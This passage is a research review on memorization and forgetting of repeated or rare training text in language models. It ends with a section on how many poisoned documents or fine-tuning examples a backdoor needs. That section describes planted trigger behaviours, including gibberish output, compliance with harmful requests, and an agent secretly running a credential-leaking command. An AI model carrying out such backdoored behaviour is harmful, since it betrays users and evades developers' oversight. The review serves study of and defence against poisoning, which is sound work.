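Memorizing repeated text can make a model worse at predicting other text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiments, 90% of these tokens were unique and the other 10% were repeats of a small set of text. When that set was 0.1% of the data and the model trained on it 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half its size trained without repetition.

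Repeating a larger set a few times or a tiny set very many times did little damage. The damage peaked in between, at about the point where the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in this range the model can memorize the repeated text, but doing so uses a large part of its capacity.

The ability to copy from the prompt suffered most. The researchers tested this with the first paragraph of a *Harry Potter* book, repeated 11 times in a row. When repeated data made up 3% of the training data, at the most harmful number of repeats, some models did only as well on this test as normal models a third of their size, while their general loss matched that of a model about 15% smaller. The repetition also damaged induction heads, parts of the network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Fine-tuning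 on other data made the models forget the repeated text, but they still performed worse than models that had never trained on it.

All the models in that study trained on the same number of tokens, so the small ones had far more data per parameter than the large ones. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with the amount of data matched to model size, mostly using 20 tokens per parameter as the reference point. They again devoted 10% of training to repeated documents and varied only how many documents shared that 10%. Loss on held-out text was again worst at an intermediate number of repeats:

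| Parameters | Most harmful number of repeats | Size of the repeated set |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million | about 1,400 | about 50,000 tokens |
| 344 million | about 155 | about 4.5 million tokens |

The peak loss was only 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition. But loss falls slowly as computation increases, so a small difference in loss can represent a lot of wasted computation. At its worst point, the 344-million-parameter model was as good as a model trained with 67% of the computation and no repeats.

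The most harmful number of repeats fell almost in inverse proportion to model size. Extending the fitted line gives about six repeats for a model with 10 billion parameters and less than one, which is impossible, for models above roughly 60 billion. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore take the line as a sign that the capacity to memorize grows faster than the amount of computation, rather than as an exact prediction for very large models.

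The peak also appeared in linear regression, a much simpler method of fitting a formula to data. The regression could use only some of the variables that determined the outcome. The missing variables push the outcome up or down in each example. Across many different examples these pushes largely cancel out, but every copy of an example has the same push, so the regression fits it as if it were a real pattern. With only a few copies, the repeated examples have too little weight to matter, and a very small repeated set distorts only a small part of the formula. The harm is greatest when the repeated set has a lot of weight and is too large for the distortion to stay confined to a small part of the formula. This suggests that the peak is a general statistical effect and does not depend on the design of language models.

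### Repeating all of the pretraining data

Repeating the whole corpus is much less harmful, at least for a few epochs. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) to find out what developers should do when they run out of fresh text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that trained for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens. This result is the source of the common rule that training for up to about four epochs is nearly as good as training on fresh data.

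They summarized the declining value of repetition in a formula for *D′*, the amount of fresh data that would be equally useful:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

*U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and *R\** is a constant estimated at about 15. Four epochs are therefore worth about 3.7 epochs of fresh data, and 16 epochs are worth about 10.5. No amount of repetition can bring the total above about 16 epochs of fresh data. The formula is too optimistic for runs where the loss starts rising partway through, as it did in some runs with 44 epochs.

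The four-epoch rule is about loss on held-out text, so it gives no assurance about privacy. A model can have almost the same loss after four epochs as after one epoch of fresh data, but it has been trained on every private record in the corpus four times.

Repetition can also keep helping beyond four epochs. With only 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss by using 20 to 60 times as many epochs and parameters as the usual rule for single-epoch training suggests. This used about 7,000 times as much computation, so it makes sense only when data is much scarcer than computing power.

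Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, argue that the value of a repeat depends on how much the model has forgotten since the last one. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on fresh web text and measured how much lower its loss was on text from earlier in training than on unseen text. This difference mostly disappeared after another 1 to 5 billion tokens. In a separate test with repeats 4 billion tokens apart, the loss fell at the same rate as with fresh data, although the limited variety of the repeated text still made the final result worse.

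They then repeated 800 million tokens of math problems, mixing in different amounts of web text to lengthen each epoch. Accuracy on a math test peaked after about 30 epochs when an epoch was 850 million tokens long, after about 125 when it was 950 million, and after about 175 when it was 1.6 billion. Doubling the length to 3.2 billion made little further difference.

Spacing is unlikely to explain all of this. Going from 850 to 950 million tokens lengthens the gap between repeats by only 12%, but it triples the amount of web text. Zuo and colleagues found that adding 50 million tokens of web text to the mathematics problems greatly improved results, and concluded that variety matters as well as spacing. They also tested only one small model and one subject.

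Zuo and colleagues suspect that larger models may need wider spacing because they forget more slowly. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) inserted documents into the last 50 billion tokens of training for a model with 1 billion parameters. Documents from the first sixth of that stage still had up to 21% of their peak effect on the model at the end, more than 40 billion tokens later. The effect lasted much longer than in the smaller model, but the learning rate in this run also fell to zero, so later text overwrote less of what the model had learned earlier. For scientific papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect on the model's predictions grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures. Even with 32 copies, exposures were on average about 1.5 billion tokens apart, which may be why each one still had its full effect.

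### Repeating a fine-tuning set

In fine-tuning, repetition can be better than fresh data. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of long step-by-step reasoning, keeping the number of gradient steps fixed and varying how many different examples those steps covered. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests after 128 epochs on 400 examples than after one epoch on 51,200. The researchers had chosen the learning rate that worked best for a single epoch, so the comparison did not favour repetition.

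Accuracy stopped improving once the model could predict nearly every token of its training examples. For Olmo 3, this happened at around 16 to 32 epochs. Training for longer could lower accuracy. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 8% on the tests after one epoch, 29% after 8, and 12% after 128.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from the model learning to finish its answers. After one epoch, Olmo 3 finished only 24% of its answers before reaching the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished answer cannot be correct. In another experiment, training on examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, and sometimes better. Both results suggest that the model was mainly learning to use abilities it already had. Kopiczko and colleagues propose this as one explanation but still regard the cause as an open problem. Many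 epochs on 200 examples also did less damage to general knowledge, as measured by a broad test, than the same number of steps on fresh examples.

### Why the results are compatible

Where their conditions overlap, the pretraining studies agree that a few repeats did little harm, whether they covered part of the data or all of it. Severe damage came from repeating a small set around a hundred times or more. The size of the repeated text relative to the model helps explain the difference. Hernandez and colleagues did the most damage to their 800-million-parameter model with about 100 million repeated tokens, or one token for every eight parameters. In Muennighoff and colleagues' four-epoch run, the repeated text came to about five tokens per parameter, 40 times as much. A model can memorize the smaller set almost completely, which impairs its other learning, but four passes are far too few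 for it to do the same with the larger one.

The fine-tuning result depends on measuring success by how well models solve problems, whereas the pretraining studies mostly judged models by their loss on held-out text. In the experiments of Kopiczko and colleagues, that loss rose with more epochs, so the models that were best at solving problems were badly overfitted by the usual pretraining standard.

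Pretraining and fine-tuning also have different purposes. Pretraining has to supply most of a model's knowledge, and repeating a document adds no new facts. The fine-tuned models had already learned mathematics and science, so a few hundred examples were enough to show them how to reason at length and finish with an answer. If the tests had required facts missing from pretraining, 128 epochs on 400 examples could have taught the models only the facts in those examples.

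## What happens to text that a model sees only a few times?

Training a language model once on an ordinary passage makes the model assign that passage a slightly higher probability, and later training erases most of that gain. The model can rarely reproduce the passage word for word at any stage. A small minority of rare passages appear to stay memorized, but the model could have completed some of these without having trained on them.

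Theoretical work suggests that models will memorize some rare examples, because under certain conditions a learner that ignores them cannot reach the best possible accuracy.

### Why memorizing rare examples can improve accuracy

The theory grew out of a puzzle about classifiers, models that assign labels such as "bird" to inputs such as photographs. Classifiers often fit 95% to 100% of their training labels but get only 50% to 80% of new examples right. They even fit labels that are plainly mistaken, which standard theory treats as a sign of overfitting. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that fitting labels this closely can be necessary for the best accuracy on new examples. Feldman defines a label as memorized if the classifier predicts it after training on that example but probably would not have otherwise. Counterfactual memorization makes the same comparison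 for text.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, cover many species, in flight or in foliage, close up or far away. Some subpopulations are common, but the data has a long tail, meaning that rare ones together make up a large share of it. Feldman also assumes that a classifier cannot label a subpopulation reliably until it has trained on at least one example of it.

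In a training set of *n* examples, many subpopulations will then appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/*n* of all data, another *n* examples will probably include it again, so learning its label improves accuracy. If it is an outlier that will almost never recur, learning its label barely helps. A learner cannot distinguish these cases from a single example, so skipping the outliers would mean skipping the useful examples too, and it does best to memorize them all.

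Feldman turned this into a lower bound on error:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples not fitted)

The cost per example, τ₁, is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in the training set:

τ₁ = E[α² × (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α × (1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is a subpopulation's share of all data, and E averages over the values that α might have. The chance that a subpopulation turns up exactly once in *n* draws is proportional to α × (1 − α)^(n−1), so the formula gives most weight to the values of α that make a single appearance most likely.

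Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and *n* = 50,000 training examples. The subpopulation frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and each of these that the learner fails to fit lowers its accuracy by about 0.47/*n*. Fitting none of them would lower accuracy by 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points. With ten equally common classes, guesses are right a tenth of the time, which reduces the drop to about 7 points. That is large compared with the best possible error of about 15%.

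The bound depends on how frequent the subpopulations in the data are. If few have a frequency near 1/*n*, τ₁ is negligible and the learner can ignore single examples with almost no loss of accuracy. Wrong labels reduce the benefit of memorizing single examples, but memorizing is still the best policy as long as the observed label is the most likely one. In a common subpopulation, however, the learner can detect a wrong label from the other examples.

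Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on photographs. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and compared the models that had trained on a given photograph with those that had not. About 32% of the photographs had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing these lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The difference is modest, but it is notable because the memorized set contained many outliers and mislabelled photographs, which might be expected to help accuracy less than random ones.

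The theory also predicts that accuracy on some test photographs depends on one particular training photograph. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test photographs, 2.92% of the test set, for which accuracy depended noticeably on a memorized training photograph. For 1,298 of them, only one training photograph had this effect, and it usually looked like the test photograph.

Zheng and Jiang ran the first such check on language tasks in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022). A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts their results as support for the theory but cautions that the theory's assumptions may not hold for more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

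None of this implies that a language model will reproduce a passage after one exposure. To do so, it would have to memorize dozens of tokens rather than a single label. Classifiers also commonly train for dozens of epochs, so they see an example dozens of times even if it occurs only once in the dataset. And the bound describes what a learner must do to be accurate, but not whether a single gradient step is enough to do it.

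### What one exposure does to a language model

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) measured the effect of one exposure in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They resumed training partly trained Pythia models and put a new 224-token passage in the first batch. The passages came from sources such as news, novels and code published after the Pile's cutoff date. Over the next 200 steps, they prompted the model with pieces of the passage and recorded the longest stretch it reproduced exactly.

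With 128 sequences in each batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced about 12 tokens per passage at its best, averaged over 16 passages. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each passage, it reproduced about 5. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the model saw the passage, probably because the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, spreads the effect of each gradient over many steps.

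These conditions favoured memorization. Each batch in Pythia's original pretraining held 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a 224-token passage would have been about one part in 9,400 of the batch, compared with one in 128 in the experiment. The experiment's learning rate was also about twice the original rate at that point in training. Since recall fell as batches grew, Huang and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a model with fewer than 6.9 billion parameters could recite an arbitrary passage after one exposure in pretraining. Much larger models may differ, since the 70-billion-parameter models that Singh and colleagues tested could complete a few Wikipedia articles after a single additional pass.

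Extraction tests do find sequences that a model completes word for word even though its training data seem to contain only one or two copies. Huang and colleagues examined the rarest 6% of a sample of sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized, and sorted them into four patterns:

| Pattern | Share | What the text is like | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | A fixed frame whose variable part is usually in the prompt | Program code in which one function's name determines the next |
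| Variation | 21% | A common text with different spacing, punctuation or wording | A Bible verse in a slightly different layout |
| Induction | 17% | A number series or a repeating sequence | A table of steadily rising numbers |
| Composition | 8% | Familiar parts that the prompt shows how to combine | Medical abbreviations, each followed by its full name |

In some of these cases, the search missed copies because it counted only exact matches. In others, the model did not have to memorize the sequence, since versions saved before it appeared in training could already produce it or a close variant.

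This casts doubt on some of the rare text that Prashanth and colleagues classified as recollection. They noticed that recollected prose was often legal or religious, and suspected that the model had learned the small differences between versions of a familiar text. If so, the model had seen most of the wording many times, and the recollection figures overstate how much it learned from a few exposures.

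A few dozen exposures have a much larger effect. In further runs, Huang and colleagues found that a 2.8-billion-parameter model recited longer stretches after 20 exposures than a 160-million-parameter model did after 40. Models resumed from a later point in pretraining also recited more than those resumed from an earlier point. Some of the recited tokens did not come from memory, since a matching model that had never trained on the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the smaller model recited.

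### How the trace fades

Recitation tests alone may exaggerate forgetting, because they miss traces too faint for the model to recite. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) instead defined forgetting by the success of a privacy attack. A model has forgotten an example *k* steps after last training on it if the attack's success rate is no higher than a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 50% for a membership attack, forgetting means the attacker can only guess whether the example was in the training data.

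In one experiment, researchers inserted a single batch of 4,096 random strings, with 1 to 100 copies of each distinct string, while training a 110-million-parameter language model. They then checked how highly the model ranked each string among all the strings they could have inserted. By chance, a string would typically rank near the middle. The inserted strings rose to around the top quarter, then fell back to chance level within 10,000 training steps.

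Repetition slowed forgetting. In an image classifier, the attack's precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70% for images seen ten times, but was already below 70% after 200 steps for images seen once. Unusual examples also took longer to forget than typical ones, so average forgetting rates may understate the privacy risk for people with the most distinctive data.

Jagielski and colleagues attribute forgetting to the random order of the training data. An attacker who knows the whole dataset and the exact order of batches can rerun training with and without an example and see which result matches. On a simple classifier, this attack identified examples from epoch 5 with 97% accuracy even after 95 epochs. In their account, the example still affects the final parameters, but an attacker who doesn't know the order cannot separate its small effect from the effects of all the later batches.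 For a simplified setting in which training estimates an average, the researchers proved an upper limit on how distinguishable models trained with and without the example are. This limit shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*.

Models also forget realistic text. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter Hubble models that saw the inserted texts during only one half or one quarter of the run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the model had not memorized them by the end of training, about 36,000 steps later, even though a text with 256 copies had come up about once every 47 steps for 12,000 steps. When the copies all came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread over the whole run. They therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training, though they note that their tests give only a lower bound on what a model retains.

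### When exposures to a fact add up

If each exposure to a fact leaves a trace that fades, a model can build up knowledge of the fact only if it sees the fact again before the trace is gone. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied this with passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They inserted the passages into the continued training of OLMo models, predecessors of Olmo 3, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Some passages appeared once, some ten times word for word, 100 steps apart, and some ten times in different paraphrases.

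The researchers tracked the log probability the model gave a key phrase at the end of each test sentence. Some test sentences were copied from the passage, some were paraphrases, and others required combining several of its statements. For all three kinds, the log probability jumped after each exposure to the passage and then declined. The jump was largest for the original wording and smallest for combined statements.

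The decline followed a simple rule. If *R* is the share of the gain that remains *t* steps after the peak that followed the last exposure, then

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log(t₂ / t₁)

The model therefore loses as much of the gain between 10 and 100 steps as it does between 100 and 1,000, so forgetting is fast at first and then slows. This is power-law forgetting, because when log probability falls linearly with the logarithm of time, probability falls as a power of time. The constant *a* sets the speed.

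Chang and colleagues extended the fitted line to the point where *R* reaches zero, meaning none of the gain remains. They call this point the learnability threshold, the longest interval between exposures at which a fact can still accumulate. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 10,000 steps. A model that sees a fact every 2,000 steps builds on what is left of earlier exposures, and the fact eventually becomes probable enough for the model to state it. If the model sees the fact only every 20,000 steps, it starts from nothing each time, however long training lasts. The researchers propose this as an explanation for why language models know so little about obscure subjects.

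The threshold is an extrapolation, and Chang and colleagues expect it to vary with the kind of fact and the number of related facts in the corpus. It also depends on the training setup. When they cut the batch size to a sixteenth, each exposure produced a larger gain, but the threshold, measured in tokens, became dozens of times shorter. Traces can last a long time under other conditions, as in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, where the learning rate was falling to zero.

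The larger OLMo model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but models later in training gained no more than earlier ones. Huang and colleagues, however, found that later versions of Pythia recited longer stretches of text. The two results are compatible if later versions start with better predictions, because the same gain in log probability can then make the correct token the most probable one, as exact recitation requires.

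Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases on every kind of test sentence, but those gains tended to fade faster. At the middle stage of training, the constant *a* for the original wording was 0.25 with identical copies and 0.21 with paraphrases. The two methods gave similar results by the end of the experiment.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* that more varied restatements help a model learn facts more than paraphrases do. They used 36 recent research papers, court opinions and medical case reports, and had a language model rewrite each as a blog post, a textbook passage and a set of questions and answers. They inserted the originals, paraphrases or rewrites into training 100 times, keeping the total number of inserted tokens equal. In a setup close to original pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the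 rewrites correctly answered 42.3% of multiple-choice questions about the documents' facts, compared with 37.2% for one trained on the originals. But the model trained on the originals gave a higher probability to the documents' exact phrases. Paraphrases helped only with smaller batches, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about their value.

The facts in a rare document can still be common in the training data. A court ruling might occur once in a corpus that also contains many articles about it. Each article exposes the model to the facts again but does little to help it reproduce the ruling's text.

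### Apparently lost text that returns

Some rare sequences seem to disappear and then become extractable again without the model seeing them again. In *Uncovering Latent Memories*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2024) tracked sequences that Pythia-1B and the 7-billion-parameter model Amber had apparently trained on only once. They prompted each model with 32 tokens and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn its output into the true next 64 tokens. They repeated this at about ten points during a stretch of training.

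The models never memorized the vast majority of these sequences. For the rest, the number of edits rose and fell, with no general trend towards forgetting. Some sequences needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 and fewer than 10 later. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories and suggest that further training acts on them like random noise, changing what the model outputs without erasing what it has stored.

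To test this, they tried 200 sets of small random changes to the parameters at step 10,000 and kept the best result for each sequence. This recovered many of the latent sequences, but it did not recover sequences that the model never reproduced during the period or had not yet trained on. The latent sequences also had much lower loss than the others, even while the model failed to reproduce them.

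The low loss suggests a simple explanation for much of the effect. Greedy decoding picks only the most likely token, so a correct token that is a close second does not appear, and one wrong token can change the rest of the continuation. A slight shift in the parameters, from training or random noise, can then make the model start or stop producing the whole sequence while the underlying probabilities hardly change.

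It is less certain that the models learned these sequences from one exposure. The published examples include a Creative Commons licence notice, a website disclaimer and an automated chat message, which all resemble the templates and variations that Huang and colleagues identified. The search for repeats covered only the period under study, so it would have missed earlier copies. Duan and colleagues chose the latent sequences because the model later reproduced them, but they did not choose the untrained sequences that way. A better control would be untrained sequences that the model could still complete later.

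Because of latent memories, a failed extraction test is poor evidence that a text is gone. Huang and colleagues found further support for this when they tested two methods of making a small GPT-Neo model unlearn passages it could reproduce. After unlearning, 22% of the passages were still fully extractable with the original prompts, and 56% were with slightly altered prompts.

The Hubble timing result is harder to attribute to hidden memory, because Wei and colleagues tested their inserted passages using loss, the measure that exposed the latent sequences. Most likely, the model gradually forgets most rare text but remains close to being able to recite a small set of sequences, many of which were predictable to begin with.

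### Why some rare text lasts

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* offers an explanation based on the directions in which training moves the parameters. For any text, one direction would lower the model's loss on it fastest. Gradient alignment measures how closely an update follows that direction, from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (the opposite direction). An update with alignment near 1 improves the model's memory of the text, one near 0 changes the model but leaves its loss on the text about the same, and one near −1 damages its memory of the text.

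The researchers split each update into parts, such as the contribution of one training example, and calculated the effect of each part on the loss for a text *x*:

change in loss on *x* = −(sensitivity of *x*) × (size of the part) × (alignment)

Sensitivity is how much the loss on *x* changes when the parameters change. The effects of all the parts add up to the total change in loss from that update.

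They applied this to Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they compared four groups of 32 sequences: memorized sequences with more than five copies in the training data, memorized sequences with five or fewer, unmemorized sequences with many copies, and unmemorized sequences with few. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training on a memorized sequence was unusually effective at lowering the loss on that same sequence. The alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for heavily duplicated memorized sequences, about 0.25 for rare memorized sequences, and about 0.18 for unmemorized sequences.

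The groups differed more in how other training data affected them. For heavily duplicated memorized sequences, alignment with the rest of the data turned negative early and kept falling. Other updates constantly overwrote these sequences, mainly in the model's lower layers, and further copies had to restore them. For rare memorized sequences, the alignment stayed close to zero on average, so other updates barely affected them and they could last without repetition. The overwriting was weaker in larger models, which fits earlier findings that larger models forget less.

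The evidence is thin because each group had only 32 sequences. The researchers also simulated one update at each saved version of the model instead of tracing the updates from which the model actually learned each sequence. The simulation left out the part of the optimizer that carries over earlier gradients and estimated another part from samples.

The account also largely fails to explain why particular rare texts stay memorized. Rare sequences that the model did not memorize had near-zero alignment with other data too, so a lack of interference from other updates cannot be why the model memorized the others. The clearest difference was that the memorized sequences responded more strongly to their own training (0.25 compared with 0.18).

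The timing suggests another reason. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, the loss on rare memorized sequences already differed from the loss on the comparison groups. If copies are spread at random, the model has at most a 5% chance of having seen a text with five copies by then. Most of these sequences must therefore have been easier to predict before the model trained on them, either because their wording is ordinary or because the corpus contains near-copies that the exact count missed.

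## How many poisoned examples does a backdoor need?

Adding clean data hardly changes the number of poisoned examples a simple backdoor needs. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough, but the number has ranged from about 15 to more than 750, depending on the planted behaviour and the training setup.

### The fixed-share assumption

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, made the usual assumption that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data. They set this poison rate at 0.1%, or 1 billion tokens per trillion. They considered this realistic, citing an estimate that outsiders could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the changes to appear in the copies that developers download. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then fine-tuned them into assistants.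 Three of the four planted behaviours still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. The simplest, producing gibberish after a trigger, lasted even at a poison rate of 0.001%.

If a backdoor requires a fixed share of the corpus, larger models are safer, because their corpora are larger and an attacker must supply more documents. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, 0.1% of the corpus is 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 million tokens for one with 13 billion. At 1,680 tokens per document, that is about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the same share would be almost 9 million documents.

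The experiments of Zhang and colleagues could not test this assumption. All their models trained on the same amount of text, so 0.1% was 100 million tokens for every model size.

### The 72 pretraining runs

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the corpus. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. That gave 12 combinations. To vary the amount of clean data without changing the model, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual number of tokens, which added 12 more. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, which set arbitrary details such as the order of the data, for a total of 72 models.

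The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish after a trigger. This can be measured during pretraining, while many other backdoors can only be measured after fine-tuning. The researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. If the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50, the text had clearly deteriorated. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the backdoor failed at every size.

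The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Their share of the largest corpus was

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The table gives the same calculation for each model size. The last column shows roughly how far training had progressed when the backdoor began to work. These figures come from charts published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

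| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 poisoned documents | Backdoor began to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% of the way through |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% |

The smallest model learned the backdoor last and had the weakest version of it at the end of training, the opposite of what we would expect if success depended on the share of poisoned documents in the training data. In that case, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to match the smallest. With 500 poisoned documents, results were similar across the four model sizes, and all four models learned the backdoor between about 25% and 55% of the way through training.

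Because the team tried only three counts, the final results show only that the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. The same runs would have succeeded and failed if the requirement had doubled from 110 to 220 as the corpus grew. The point in training when gibberish began to appear gives a narrower estimate. It began after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, 100 to 200 in the 2-billion-parameter model, and 150 to 250 in the smallest. The runs with 100 poisoned documents therefore seem to have used them all just before the backdoor would have started to work.

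The clearest evidence against the fixed-share assumption comes from the two smaller model sizes. At each size, the amount of clean data varied fourfold, but the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. The comparison across all four sizes is weaker evidence because larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would hide a small reduction in the poison's effect caused by the extra clean data. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a mathematical mechanism for the constant count, but only in a model of a single artificial neuron.

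Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. In a 15-trillion-token corpus, 250 such documents would make up about 0.000003% of the text, nearly 60 times smaller than the lowest share tested.

### Poison rate and batch density

Producing gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tested the backdoor that switches the model from English to German, which requires it to keep writing sensibly. To save computation, they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from the midpoint of its original pretraining.

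One set of runs lasted 300 steps each, with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. After training on the same number of poisoned examples, runs had similar attack success rates, even though those with lower poison rates had also trained on far more clean text.

The team also varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such batches came (every step, every second step or every fifth step). At a given share, the interval between poisoned batches made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. But when the share was higher, it took more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate.

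The researchers guess that a model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned data. Pythia trains on batches of 1,024 sequences, so 1,000 poisoned examples are spread over about ten updates if they make up 10% of each batch that contains them, but only about two if they make up 50%. If several updates are necessary, many of the examples in a dense batch are redundant.

Another of their experiments fits this guess. They gave Pythia batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, and the backdoor reached a high success rate after four of them. That is about 4,100 examples but only four gradient steps. The result was the same whether the model had previously trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches, so the amount of clean pretraining *before* the poison did not matter either. (Clean training afterwards did slowly weaken the backdoor.)

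No experiment varied the number of poisoned steps while holding everything else fixed, so the guess remains untested. The distinction matters little in practice for poison scattered through a web corpus, because two poisoned documents would rarely fall in the same batch. The number of poisoned documents and the number of poisoned steps would therefore be almost equal.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

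In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the assistant Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For every poisoned example, they included a harmful question without the trigger, answered with a refusal. They trained for one epoch and ran each setting five times. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on how often the backdoor worked for a given number of poisoned examples. The models still refused most harmful requests that had no trigger, or only a similar-looking one.

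GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, gave similar results. The language-switching backdoor's success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

To describe the trend, the researchers had a program search for simple formulas that fit the results. For Llama, it found

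attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*p*)

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *p* is the number of poisoned examples. The success rate stays the same as long as 0.86^*p* × ln(*n*) does. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln(*n*) by 5/3, and three or four more poisoned examples are enough to offset that. The formula for the Pythia runs did not depend on the amount of data at all. The researchers caution that many different formulas could fit the same points, so these are better treated as descriptions of the tested range than as laws.

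Other training choices had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and a dataset of 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. GPT-3.5 Turbo also needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. The team could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

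The number of poisoned examples needed was less stable when they were not mixed in at random. When they all came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, a backdoor took about 100 of them. More clean data did make poisoning harder in this case, as the backdoor took fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 clean ones than after 10,000. The researchers have no good explanation, but suspect that the clean fine-tuning moved the parameters to a point from which the behaviour was harder to learn. The Pythia experiment that varied the amount of earlier clean training showed no such effect, so the result may be specific to fine-tuning.

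### An agent backdoor that needed at least 750 examples

The behaviours so far involve only text, but an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands or using other software, can also be trained to take unwanted actions. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) measured how many poisoned examples such a backdoor needs. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, so that whenever the stated year was 2026, it added an unauthorised command that leaked the user's credentials. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of requests containing the trigger.

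No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even though 750 examples made up almost half of the smallest dataset. Runs commonly installed it once they had around 1,000 poisoned examples. A high share of poisoned examples did not make up for a low count, which is the study's strongest evidence that the count matters.

Pallakonda and colleagues also sorted the runs by poison rate:

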